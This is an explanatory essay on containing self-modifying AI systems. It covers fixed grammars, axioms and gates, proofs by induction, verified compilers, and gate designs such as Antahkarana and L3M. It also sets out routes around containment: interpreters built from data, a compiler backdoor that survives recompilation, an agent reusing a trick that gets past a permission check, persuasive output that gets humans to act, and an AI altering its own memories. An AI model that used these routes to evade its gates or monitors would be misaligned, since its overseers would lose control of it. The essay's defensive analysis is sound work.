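# Self-modifying AI and containment: which rules must stay fixed, and when they may be changed

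## Self-modifying programs and the three kinds of rules that govern them

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network) or the rules by which it makes such changes. Containment means keeping the system within stated limits however it changes itself. The limits might cover which files it can open, how much money it can spend or which other machines it can reach. An engineer can at least try to check once whether a program that never changes will stay within its limits, but a program that rewrites itself may later differ from the one the engineer checked. The limits are also often code themselves, sometimes on the same machine as the program.

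### Programs that rewrite programs

Almost any modern computer can run a program that changes itself, because it keeps instructions in memory in the same form as the numbers it works on. In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann observed in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that one memory can hold both instructions and numbers if the instructions are written in a numerical code and the machine can somehow tell the two apart. A program can then use arithmetic to produce new instructions.

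Burks and his co-authors wanted programs to be able to change their own instructions so that the machine could interpolate in a table. To interpolate, the machine has to fetch the entries nearest to some value. It works out where those entries are only as it runs, so it must write the computed location into the instruction that fetches them. They called this a partial substitution because it replaces only the memory location inside an instruction. A total substitution replaces the whole number stored at a place in memory. The 1945 design for a machine called EDVAC had allowed programs to alter only the addresses in their own instructions, according to a posting on a historians' mailing list, *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, and von Neumann's group relaxed the restriction soon afterwards.

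When engineers in Manchester got a stored program to work in 1948, they immediately saw the benefit of a program that could alter itself as it ran (University of Manchester, *Stored-program Computers*, 1997). Better hardware then removed most of the need, and programmers largely gave the practice up. AI has brought it back in several forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts current systems by the layer they modify: the prompt, a store of memories and skills, the model's weights (its parameters), or the scaffolding code that surrounds the model and calls it. The paper also cites a hierarchy of self-modification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose lowest level includes the polymorphic virus, a program that alters its own code without necessarily performing better.

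### Learning, changing code, and changing the rules for changing code

A robot that learns to grasp objects can change in three ways. In ordinary learning, a fixed procedure uses the robot's failed grasps to adjust the parameters of its grasping policy. In a change of code, the robot's software rewrites its own instructions, for example by adding a routine that backs off and tries again when an object slips. In a change of the rules for changing code, the software rewrites the procedure that produces such revisions, including which failures it uses, how it scores a candidate revision, and when it keeps one.

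Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use the grasping robot to separate a "learner" from an "improver", and write the two as a pair of equations:

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)
φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the learner, meaning the robot's policies, predictive models and skills. The improver φ consists of the procedures that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and accept changes. D is the experience available in round t. The operation U uses the improver to update the learner, and R revises the improver. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the improver stays fixed (φₜ₊₁ = φₜ), so only the upper line produces a change.

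Whether a system modifies its weights or its code does not determine whether it changes how it learns. Han and colleagues point out that a piece of code can encode a grasp or a schedule of experiments, and only an edit to the schedule changes how the robot goes on learning. Code does allow a wider range of changes than weights. Adjusting weights can only produce functions that the network's design can express, whereas a system free to edit a program in a general-purpose language can in principle turn it into any other program.

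There is an old puzzle about all this. If a machine's rules describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can the rules change? Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that the complete rules never do. The ones that learning alters are less pretentious, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he invited the reader to think of the Constitution of the United States. (The comparison is apter than he spelled out, since the Constitution contains the procedure for its own amendment.)

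*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) restates Turing's answer in modern terms. It groups everything changeable about an agent into one state s, including the problem solver, memory, trainer, evaluator and improver. A fixed rule T maps each state to the next: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ). T may simply run the current improvement program on the rest of the state, so the improver can change at every step while T stays the same.

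This fixed lowest level of rules does very little for containment, because a processor that executes every instruction correctly will also execute an instruction to delete the safety checks. Containment depends on which rules above that level stay fixed.

### Gates, successors and guarantees

When a system proposes a change to itself, the gate is whatever accepts or rejects the proposal. If the gate accepts, the resulting system is the successor; if not, the old version keeps running. The successor will propose changes of its own, so containment has to hold for an unlimited number of generations.

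Small failures become serious in self-modifying programs because they can carry over into later work and later models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick and retains nothing, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task and reuses the skill in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut.

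A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a proof from stated assumptions that a limit holds at every future step. Good test results are only evidence, and so are many results that come with a theorem. For example, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for accepting revisions to an agent's software. If each round tests its candidates on fresh, independent tasks, then with a probability the designer chooses in advance, no accepted revision does worse on average than the version it replaced. This result covers only a set number of rounds and tasks drawn from the same mixture as past ones, and it leaves a small chance of failure. A guarantee of containment would have to cover all rounds and leave no chance of failure, as long as its assumptions hold.

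A system's write perimeter is everything the system can alter. Anything outside it is fixed for that system, but a rule isn't good just because it lies outside. Even designs meant to make as much as possible editable have a write perimeter. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite the procedure by which it rewrites itself, and still notes that "Every implemented system has some fixed boundary".

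### Grammar, core axioms and modification protocol

Three kinds of rules govern how a system changes, and a school kitchen that revises its own menu has all of them.

The cook proposes changes on a form with two blanks, one for the ingredient to remove and one for its replacement from an approved list. The form is a grammar, a language for writing changes that determines which changes can be expressed. The cook cannot use it to propose adding a deep fryer. Partial substitution was a grammar in the same sense. A program limited to it could change the memory address an instruction referred to, but could not turn an addition into a jump.

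Core axioms are the definitions, assumptions and rules of inference used to decide whether a change counts as safe or useful. The kitchen judges each proposed dish by two of them, a definition of "nut-free" and an assumption that suppliers label their goods correctly. If somebody narrows the definition so that almond oil no longer counts as a nut product, dishes that used to fail will pass, although no recipe has changed. Turing imagined a learning machine with a built-in logical system, whose established facts might include that everything the teacher says is true. From that and "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'", the machine would derive an order and carry it out. If the proposition about the teacher were changed, the machine could no longer derive the orders that depended on it.

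The modification protocol is the procedure for proposing, checking, approving and installing a change. For a menu change, the cook hands in the form by Thursday, the dietician checks and signs it, and the new menu goes up on Monday. The dietician's signature is the protocol's gate. A cook who could amend the protocol might add a rule that silence counts as a signature. In software, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a deliberately asymmetric protocol in which the system may make its own policy stricter unaided, but a human must merge any change that loosens it.

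Each of the three can fail separately. A perfect definition of "nut-free" doesn't protect anyone if menus are posted unsigned, and even a diligent dietician will sign the wrong forms if the definition is bad.

### Koch's division and his four regimes

In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) proposes a different classification, meant to cover human minds as well as machines. Functional rules constrain what a system does, modification mechanisms change those rules, and evaluation criteria select or judge the changes. When a neural network trains, its weights are functional rules, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) is a modification mechanism, and the loss function (the score the optimizer is designed to lower) can serve as an evaluation criterion.

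The two divisions overlap but don't match exactly. Core axioms correspond fairly well to Koch's evaluation criteria, though they also include the rules for reasoning towards a verdict. The modification protocol belongs mostly with his mechanisms, except that its gate applies a criterion. His scheme has no separate category for grammar and would treat it as a limit on what a mechanism can produce. Grammar deserves a separate name in a discussion of containment because it rules a change out before anyone has to judge it. Koch's functional rules are mostly what the other rules govern, namely the menu itself.

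Koch then sorts systems into four regimes, according to the deepest thing that a change reaches.

| Regime | What changes | What holds still | Artificial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only states and outputs | Rules, mechanisms and criteria | An automaton with a fixed table of transitions |
| Local | A low-level rule | The mechanism and the criterion | Weight updates, if the optimizer is part of the system |
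| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | The criterion | A search over network designs, if the search program is part of the system |
| Evaluative | The criterion | Some other standard, while the judgement lasts | None that is uncontroversial |

On this scale, a system enters the structural regime when it rewrites its grammar or protocol, and the evaluative regime when it rewrites its core axioms. Replacing the gate can put it in either regime, depending on whether the new gate applies the old standard.

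Koch separates what a system represents about itself from what it can causally control, and calls a change blind when no internal representation of the target plays a part in making it. Depth in this scheme doesn't depend on self-knowledge, so a blind change can reach as deep as a deliberate one. Containment therefore depends on the write perimeter, whether or not the system represents the rule it is overwriting.

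Which regime a system falls under also depends on the time span considered. Koch gives the example of the withdrawal reflex, which follows a fixed rule over a few seconds, although conditioning can change the spinal circuits behind it over longer periods. An AI system may likewise stay fixed throughout one run and be quite different in the next.

### Where the system ends

Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch uses the term when the system's own functioning produces the change. If an outside trainer alters a model, the model has been modified but has not modified itself. If one treats the model and its optimizer as a single system, the same arithmetic on the same weights is self-modification. Both descriptions are correct, but Koch requires an analysis to state which system it means and not switch partway, because widening the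 boundary changes the object under study without showing that the original model gained any power.

Whether a claim of containment holds can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. A laboratory might truthfully report that its model cannot change its own weights, while copies of that model write the training code for the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself, because it can happen through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. The training code seems safely outside the boundary if only the single model is counted, but it falls inside the write perimeter when the whole arrangement is counted. It is safer to define the boundary first and then ask what everything within it, acting together, can alter.

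Two questions follow. Can anyone guarantee containment if a system's grammar, core axioms or modification protocol can change while the system is running? And does it help to allow such changes only by full-halt redeployment, in which people stop the system completely, change and check it from outside, and start the new version? In Koch's terms, a full halt would keep these rules in the fixed regime during each run, and only whoever restarts the system could change them. How much this helps depends on what people can establish about the new version while the system is off, and on how much of it the old version wrote.

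## The argument that a guarantee needs fixed rules

The argument for fixed rules starts from the fact that nobody can inspect the future versions a guarantee has to cover, because the system hasn't written them yet. Mathematicians can't check every whole number either, but they can prove a statement about all of them by induction. They prove the statement for the first number, then prove that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

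### The proof by induction

Write L(s) for "version s stays within the limit", and s → s′ for "the rules permit a change from version s to version s′". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. L(s₀). The first version stays within the limit.
2. If L(s) and s → s′, then L(s′). Every permitted change preserves the limit.
3. Therefore L(sₙ) for every n. All later versions stay within the limit, however many there are.

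A property that the first version has and that every permitted change preserves is an invariant.

People can establish the first premise by checking one program before they start it. The second premise covers every change the system might make, and each kind of rule supports part of it. If the system can write changes only in the grammar, a proof about the whole grammar covers all of them. As long as the core axioms are true and the reasoning from them is valid, any change they show to be safe is safe. The modification protocol installs a change only after it has been shown to be safe.

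Some working software already relies on this argument. Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, sets it out for compilers in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. A compiler translates programs from one language into another, and a verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. A compiler is itself a program, so the proof also holds when it translates its own source code. By induction, the result stays correct after any number of rounds. Few verified compilers can translate themselves, and the best known is CakeML. Almost everything about such a compiler may change from round to round, including its speed and memory use, but the definition of a correct translation stays the same.

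Compilers also show how much depends on the first premise. Chlipala recalls a trick that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. An attacker edits a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and to reinsert both edits whenever it compiles itself. The attacker compiles the edited compiler, installs it everywhere and then restores the clean source code. The backdoor then survives every recompilation, though it no longer appears in any source code. Even a flawless proof about the clean source might not apply to the compiler that is running.

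### A purchasing agent with a limit of 100 a day

A small example shows how the whole proof works and how it can fail. Suppose a company lets a software agent buy supplies and edit its own settings. The agent may spend at most 100 a day. It places one order a day, at first for a batch of 3 items.

- **Grammar:** the agent can write only one kind of edit, a new number for the batch size.
- **Core axiom:** an item costs 20.
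- **Modification protocol:** a gate multiplies the proposed batch size by the price in the axiom, and installs the edit only if the result is at most 100.

The agent's real spending and the gate's calculation are different quantities:

daily spending = orders per day × batch size × actual price
gate's calculation = batch size × price in the axiom

They agree because the grammar holds the number of orders at one and the axiom matches what the supplier charges. The agent starts with a batch of 3 and spends 60. On any later day when the batch size is at most 5, the agent may propose any edit. If the gate rejects the edit, the batch size stays the same. If the gate accepts it, the new batch size times 20 is at most 100, so the new batch size is at most 5. The batch size therefore never rises above 5, and daily spending never rises above 100.

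The proof doesn't depend on why the agent proposes an edit or how intelligent it is. A far more intelligent agent filling in the same form would have the same five nonzero batch sizes to choose from. This is a large part of the appeal of fixed rules, since people can't easily predict what a more capable successor will want to do.

### Changing one rule at a time

Suppose the grammar now allows edits to the number of orders per day, but the axiom and the gate stay the same. The gate still multiplies batch size by price, because its formula doesn't include the number of orders. A batch of 5 costs 100 and passes. The agent then changes one order a day to two and spends 200, although the gate would have approved each order.

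If the axiom changes to "an item costs 10", the gate accepts a batch of 10, because 10 × 10 is 100. The supplier still charges 20 per item, so the bill comes to 200. If the supplier had halved its price, the same edit would have been harmless and useful, so there are good reasons to want an axiom that can change.

A change to the protocol can cause a loss even when the formula and the price are both correct. Suppose the system now installs every edit immediately and checks it in the evening. In the morning the agent sets the batch size to 50 and places its order, which costs 1,000. In the evening the gate correctly rejects the edit and restores the old batch size, but the company has already paid for the order.

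In all of these cases, the second premise of the induction no longer applies, because it is about the changes that the original rules permit. Once the agent runs under different rules, the arrow in s → s′ stands for a different set of changes, which the proof does not cover.

If the agent's rules can change, this proof no longer holds, and a guarantee needs a different one. The agent won't necessarily overspend, though. Even after its price axiom has changed to 10, it might go on ordering 3 items a day for years.

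### Why checking present behaviour is not enough

Changing a rule does not immediately break a limit. Suppose the price axiom changes from 20 to 10 on Monday night. On Tuesday the agent buys 3 items for 60, as it did on Monday, and an auditor who compares spending with the limit finds nothing wrong. On Wednesday the agent proposes a batch of 10, the gate accepts it, and the company spends 200. To catch the problem on Tuesday, the auditor would have had to work out which edits the gate would now accept.

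Something similar happens with real agents that keep their own updates, as programs or as memories in ordinary language. *DoppelVet* (2026) found that such an agent can retain updates that its vetting software cannot tell apart but that affect safety differently. For each candidate update, its method constructs an alternative that the vetting software cannot distinguish from the candidate, then runs both from the same starting state and compares what they do before the candidate becomes permanent. In a loop of ten successive self-updates, this reduced the share of runs in which safety degraded at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%, and no run ended in a degraded state.

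Those figures are good evidence for looking ahead before installing an update, but they are not a guarantee, because comparing two runs reveals only the differences that appear in those runs. In the purchasing example, the old and new axioms give the same verdict on every batch size up to 5, so a comparison that tried only batches of 5 or fewer would find no difference.

### Adding "the rules are unchanged" to the invariant

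One way to restore the proof is to strengthen the invariant. "Spending is at most 100" becomes "the batch size is at most 5, the agent places one order a day, the price axiom reads 20, and the gate checks every edit before installing it". The original rules permit edits to the batch size only, so every permitted edit preserves the longer invariant, and the induction works again. The auditor's job also gets easier, because an altered price axiom violates the longer invariant on Monday night, two days before it costs any money.

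This repair works by keeping the rules fixed. The system's description now includes them as if they could change, but the invariant requires them to stay the same.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* puts this into practice. One of the properties that it checks is that the part of the system that proposes improvements cannot edit the criteria for accepting them. The checker goes through all 72 inputs that can reach a small model of the acceptance gate. The project also supplies deliberately broken models, one for each of the five properties in this group, and the checker has to reject every one and produce a counterexample. (A checker with a bug that made it approve everything would otherwise look like a great success.)

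The checks are as good as a proof for the small model, but they are only evidence about the full software, because the model leaves out the learned components. The project reruns the checks for each new release to establish that its safety properties still hold. It has not yet produced an inductive proof that would remove the bound on the model's size.

Stating in an invariant that something stays unchanged doesn't by itself keep it unchanged. If the purchasing agent can edit the file that contains the gate's code, it can alter the gate without filling in the form. The proof assumed that the form was the only way to make a change, which has to be true of the computer as well as the grammar.

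*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this worry. It considers programs that read their own source code, simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and rewrite themselves accordingly. It proves that a finite series of modifications can lead from a starting program of this kind to any source code, including versions without the safety rule. No safety rule written into the program is therefore secure, and the paper concludes that such rules have to lie outside the write perimeter, enforced by something the program cannot modify. The theorem shows that a path to an unsafe version exists, not that the program will take it, but a guarantee has to rule that path out.

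Fixed rules can still leave a system a lot of freedom. Chlipala suggests that designers draw up a menu of behaviours they have already shown to be safe and let the system choose exactly one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", within a range people have approved. The purchasing agent's menu is a handful of batch sizes. A compiler's menu could include optimisations nobody has thought of yet, as long as each meets the fixed definition of a correct translation.

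Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, doubts that people can write down the right invariants at the start and then leave them alone. He expects a self-modifying system to discover and refine them gradually, together with the humans and other AI systems that have a stake in them, and often to satisfy them only approximately. He has a point, and it applies to the limit as well as to the rules, since a company that grows may need to spend 500 a day. But he also wants the refinement process to be fair and to stay fair through later revisions. Fairness is then a property that every revision has to preserve, so his proposal would still need an inductive argument, or at least a rough version of one.

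### Allowing only rule changes with a proof

The purchasing company may have a good reason to change the rules. Five daily orders of one item cost the same as one order of five and might suit a small storeroom better, but the frozen grammar can't express them. So the company might allow the rules to change if somebody first proves that the new rules keep the limit.

Suppose the agent proposes to add the number of orders to the grammar, and to replace the gate's test with this one:

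orders per day × batch size × 20 ≤ 100

The proof is that, if the price really is 20, the new gate calculates exactly what the agent will spend, so it can't accept an edit that breaks the limit. But the company needs to install the new gate before the new grammar. If it installs the grammar an hour earlier, the agent can use that hour to set up two orders of 5. Installing the gate first is harmless, because with one order a day the old and new tests give the same result.

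The invariant now has to describe the rules as well as the spending. A version satisfies it if the version keeps the limit and its rules permit only changes to versions that also satisfy the invariant. Although this definition refers to itself, it picks out a definite set of versions, the largest in which every version keeps the limit and no permitted change leads outside the set. The original agent belongs to that set, and so does the agent with the new grammar and the new gate. The agent with the price axiom of 10 doesn't, even on the Tuesday when it spends 60.

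Verification researchers were proving properties of self-modifying programs well before the current AI systems. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) describes work by Cai and colleagues that treats a program's instructions as a data structure and reasons about how they change. It also cites a proof by Bonfante and colleagues that a self-modifying program can be rewritten as one that doesn't modify itself. It is therefore possible in principle to prove properties of code that changes. However, people have to write the invariants for Cai's method by hand, and the 2019 paper describes both approaches as too abstract to use in practice. Few people seem to have connected this work with AI safety. When Bukatin looked for studies of invariants in self-modifying systems, he found little apart from research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one rarely cited paper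 from 1995.

If proved rule changes are allowed, the company has to prove claims about gates. It can check a batch size with one multiplication, but to check a new gate it has to show something about every edit the gate would ever accept, and no program can settle that question correctly for every possible gate. Some of the facts also cannot be proved. Logic cannot show that the supplier now charges 10, so changing the price axiom would need a further assumption, perhaps that the supplier's signed price list is accurate. The company would then rely on that assumption instead of the old axiom.

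Something also has to check the proofs. If the proof-checker can change too, the system needs a proof about its next proof-checker. It may be unable to produce one, because a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, calls this the Löbian obstacle.

*svenvs*, a collection of machine-checked proofs and demonstration programs by the developer emberian, describes a design in which an AI may change its policies, its specification and even its proof-checker, provided that each change comes with a proof that it preserves safety. The basic safety requirement is only that the operator can always bring the system back to a recovered state, which the project calls "home". The AI may rewrite its own off-switch only if the new one is no weaker and still works within a deadline.

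Even here, the definition of "home" stays fixed. The proofs also cover replacing the proof-checker's trusted core while the system runs, though the project has not done this live. The system relies on one unproven assumption, but only to certify a successor with a stronger logic. This is a real guarantee for a carefully built system whose rules can change, though emberian notes that it covers the gate and not the AI's values.

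### Calls for an unchangeable core

People on AI safety forums have asked for an unchangeable core for years, usually without a formal argument. One commenter held that any AI able to modify itself "ought to have a hard barrier where there is code that can't be modified", and also thought that a century or so with AIs that couldn't modify themselves at all would be a reasonable precaution. A forum post from 2025 called for an "Immutable Containment Kernel", a control layer that the AI cannot rewrite and that all its actions on the world must pass through. Another contributor proposed safety principles fixed in the code, with a cryptographic check at runtime to detect tampering. Another proposed a read-only core of values but left its contents blank, arguing that no single person had the standing to fill them in.

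Other participants replied that read-only code is easy to get around. An AI could copy its program into ordinary memory, edit the copy and run that, or write a new AI from scratch with the same goals. One answer was that these workarounds matter only if the AI also controls its own inputs and outputs. A web page might simulate a different browser, but the page still runs inside the real one and has only the privileges the real one grants it.

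That answer is a reason to prefer the containment kernel to a plain ban on editing code. Suppose the purchasing agent's company has a bank that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above 100. However the agent rewrote its grammar, its price axiom and its gate, it couldn't spend more than 100 a day from that account. The guarantee would still need a fixed rule, but the rule could restrict payments rather than the agent's edits. For the guarantee to hold, the agent would also have to have no other way to pay.

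## The grammar: limiting which changes can be written

The bank's cap on payments applies when an agent's decisions turn into spending. A grammar applies much earlier, by limiting what the agent can propose. The purchasing agent's form had one blank, for the batch size, so the agent had no way to propose switching off its gate. Such restrictions work well for numbers and short lists of options, but they are much weaker once the agent can write free text that a language model will later read.

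### Forbidden changes and inexpressible changes

To keep an agent from editing its own tests, an engineer can forbid such edits or have the agent write its changes in a language that cannot express them.

The simplest way to ban a change is to instruct the agent not to make it, but this works only as long as the agent follows the instruction. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the task prompt forbids a self-modifying coding agent from touching the tests, the evaluation infrastructure or the records of its runs.

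*PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines bans with a grammar. A small language model improves the software around itself while its weights stay frozen. To edit its prompt, the model fills in a template with fields for the role, the requirements, the response format and the temperature (which sets how random the model's answers are). The template has no field for the program's control flow, so a prompt edit can't change it. When the model edits the solver, the function that decides how to call the model and check its answers, it writes ordinary Python, and here the system relies on bans and tests. Trying to edit either of the two functions that call the model raises an error. The system also rejects any solver that contains Python's command for pausing, and any edit that imports the logging module, because these would disrupt the timing and logging of the tests.

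A ban covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, a solver banned from pausing can still waste ten seconds by counting to a very large number. The template avoids this problem because it excludes everything it has no field for, including tricks nobody has thought of.

A grammar also needs enforcing, usually by software that reads the agent's output and ignores whatever doesn't fit. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), the agent that proposes improvements submits a single JSON object (text arranged in named fields), and the rest of its output goes unread.

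Programming languages offer a stricter version. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs an agent and carries out its requests) in which agents write new tools for themselves in Lean, a language that doubles as a proof checker. Every operation that touches a file, the network or another program requires a token as an input, and the runtime creates tokens only for the permissions an agent already has. A tool that calls the network without the network token will not build, because the call is missing an input. A tool's type lists the tokens it requires, so a reader can see what the tool may do without reading the rest of the code.

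Eisenach and colleagues clearly state the limits of such guarantees. They prove that a file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's own directories, but the proof covers only the text of the path, not what the path refers to. A symbolic link is a file that points somewhere else, so a path that looks harmless can still lead outside, and L3M has to check for links while it runs. No theorem covers the build process either, which L3M relies on to prevent forged tokens.

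### A grammar that grows inside a fixed one

A narrow language rules out useful changes along with dangerous ones. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that answers questions about a merchant's transactions by combining a few operators. In one set-up the agent has nine operators, all of which summarise a whole table. It can add up all the transactions, but it can't write "the total for each buyer", so it can't work out which buyer spent the most.

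The system lets the agent add operators while it runs. The model writes each new operator twice, and both versions must give the same result on every test record. The operator must also satisfy conservation laws stated in terms of already trusted operators. For example, the totals for each buyer must sum to the overall total. Over two rounds of additions, the number of question types the agent could answer rose from 10 to 336.

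The grammar has changed at runtime here, but only within a smaller language that stays fixed. New operators can call trusted operators and little else, and the model can't widen that language by itself. A separate admission test checks whether new operators are correct. It rejected all 138 deliberately broken operators when the second version was independent, but let 10 through when both versions contained the same bug. As long as the sandbox holds, a broken operator that passes the test can give a merchant the wrong total but can't open a network connection.

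A fixed outer language may also help with verification. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the verification problem stays in the same class when changes remain inside a fixed envelope and all versions share the same resource limits.

### A policy language with no term for the judge

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* applies a grammar directly to containment. Its runtime, Antahkarana, assigns a risk score to each action that an AI model drafts, and a component called the control ring then decides whether to allow the action, notify someone or block it. The system may propose changes to the policy behind those decisions.

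A proposal is a policy diff, a typed edit that can change a threshold or block a category of action. The type has no way to refer to the parts that judge diffs, such as the evaluation pipeline, the verifier and the clamps that stop thresholds from loosening. An improver that received false evidence, or went wrong in some other way, could therefore propose a bad threshold but couldn't propose skipping the evaluation.

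Each diff then goes through a pipeline that the system cannot modify. The pipeline tests the new policy against a collection of prompt injections, which are texts with hidden instructions for the model, and checks on held-out data that the new policy does better than the old one. It also predicts what the diff will do on recorded cases, measures what it actually does, and closes the proposal if the two disagree. Only a diff that loosens the policy needs a human to merge it, so a fixed ordering of policies determines whether a diff does so, regardless of how the proposer labels it.

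In the project's demonstration, the system looked at a series of near misses and proposed lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. Actions that scored 0.7, which had previously gone through without a notification, would now trigger one. The diff passed every stage and took effect without human involvement because it tightened the rules.

This is a small demonstration in which one number moves in the permitted direction. Tightening can also do harm. People who get too many notifications stop reading them, and a policy that only tightens could end up blocking nearly everything. Under the ordering of policies, each of those steps would still count as an improvement in safety.

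The project's machine-checked result concerns a different part of the design, the route from a decision to an action. The control ring issues a token for each action it allows, and the effector, which carries out actions, accepts nothing without one. The project built a small model of this arrangement and had a program check all 291 reachable states. The program found no state in which an action took place without a valid token, a token worked twice, or an agent acted in a later time step after its supervisor had paused or killed it. It also found the flaw in each of three deliberately broken models, in 4, 5 and 8 steps. To compare the model with the real software's behaviour, the project replayed a million synthetic but legal traces through the model, which accepted them all. The model rejected a hand-built trace in which an action bypassed the control ring.

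The paper says it shows containment at the level of specification and constraints, and treats verifying the improver's full code as a separate task. A bug in the program that reads diffs, or a second process with permission to write to the policy file, would not show up in the 291 states. All the tests also come from the project's own suite.

A later release lets the system improve its own abilities as well as its thresholds. In one run on a small model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed. A language of thresholds and categories can't express a strategy for answering questions, so the project had to widen the grammar and build a stronger gate to judge such changes. The gate now has to reject more bad proposals, because the wider grammar no longer excludes most of them.

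### An interpreter built out of data

The strongest objection to all this is that a program can become a different program without editing its code. The critics of an unchangeable core were thinking of an AI that runs an edited copy of itself from ordinary memory. Even if the processor can't run anything stored there, the AI may be able to get the same result by running the copy through an interpreter.

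An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions from a list, so changing the list changes what it does. For example, a read-only program might process invoices by following entries such as "if the amount is over 50, ask a person". If somebody changes 50 to 5,000, the program behaves differently even though its code hasn't changed. If the entries can also store numbers, compare them and jump to other entries, the list can express any program, including a copy of the AI without its safety check.

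In forum discussions of unchangeable code, participants pointed out that this takes only some writable storage and a fixed machine that steps through it. The designers needn't have intended either one. Attackers once built a small virtual computer out of the operations of an image-compression format and hid it in a file that looked like a picture. In return-oriented programming, another attack, the intruder supplies only a list of addresses, and the processor runs the fragments of existing, unaltered code at those addresses in order.

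Language models blur the line between code and data further. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected a large model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory it could read and write. With a suitable set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The writable memory was necessary because, without it, a deterministic model that reads text of limited length is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which is much weaker.

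In a related result, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The theorem doesn't show that commercial models can do this, but some agents now run model-written programs by design. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the software calls the model with a prompt and then runs the model's answer as a program, which may call the model again.

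How much a grammar restricts therefore depends on what reads the edits. The number 0.59 in a policy diff is safe because the software only compares it with a risk score. Someone could encode a program in the digits of a longer number, but nothing would run it. The "role" field in Ling and colleagues' template restricts edits less, because a language model reads it and may treat any sentence in it as an instruction.

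### What a simulated version can do

The forum's comparison with a web page also answers the interpreter objection. A page might simulate a browser that has no security rules and approves a request for a file on the user's disk. But the simulated browser can't read the disk itself, so it has to pass the request to the real browser, which refuses it as it would a request from any other page.

An altered copy of an AI can still use only the inputs and outputs that the fixed layer allows. One participant said that simulation can get an AI past limits on what it may think, but not necessarily past limits on what it may do. The same participant hoped that a read-only goal system would help, because the AI would still judge the simulation's suggestions by its original goals. That works only if the original code does the judging. If it passes along whatever the simulation produces, the original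 goals remain in memory but have no effect.

The path from computation to action therefore has to stay fixed, and read-only code isn't enough unless it controls that path. Antahkarana is built on this principle. The project ran 432 prompt-injection attacks in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, and none led to a real action. The model could draft whatever the attacker wanted, but the effector rejected any draft without a token. Similarly, with L3M's tokens, a hidden instruction can change what the model requests but not what it is permitted to do.

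The fixed layer also has to read the AI's requests safely. In the image attack, the software that decoded the picture was supposed to be trustworthy, but it ended up running a computer the attacker had designed. A layer that accepts only an amount and an account number is much easier to defend than one that decodes pictures.

### When the output is text or code

The reply is strongest when the outputs are few and simple. Suppose instead that the fixed layer lets an AI send text to one researcher and do nothing else. An altered version running in the AI's data can also send text, and it might be far more persuasive than the original. As a forum participant observed, people already install programs because of what they read on web pages, and phishing doesn't need a flaw in the browser. The fixed layer can therefore work as designed while a person carries out an action the AI can't take itself.

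Another participant proposed training researchers to distinguish the AI's words from the output of trusted programs, or even not to look at the AI's words. Someone then asked what the point was of writing a program if you never look at its output. A more careful version was to let researchers query the AI's beliefs directly, so that the AI couldn't choose its answer. But an AI that can alter or delete its own memories can change its beliefs, and therefore the answer.

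Whether a guarantee still holds when messages can contain free text depends on what it limits. The layer can guarantee that no message leaves the company, whatever the messages say, if it controls every connection. It can't guarantee by itself that nobody makes an unauthorised payment if one of the readers has access to the bank account, because that reader could act on a message. A proof would need an assumption about how the reader behaves.

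Code that others run raises the same problem without anyone having to be persuaded. L3M handles part of it by separating permission to build a program from permission to run one. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a human can approve it. The approval covers only the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it. During a build, a step that can read private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step in the same plan.

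These rules apply only inside L3M. If a colleague copies the finished program to another machine and starts it there, it runs with the colleague's permissions, and the agent's tokens no longer matter. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to require everyone to run the agent's code under the same restrictions, or treat their machines as part of the system. Neither is practical if the agent's job is to write software for the public. The company could still guarantee some things about the agent's own machine, but not about everything the agent's programs later do.

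### Prompts, memory and weights

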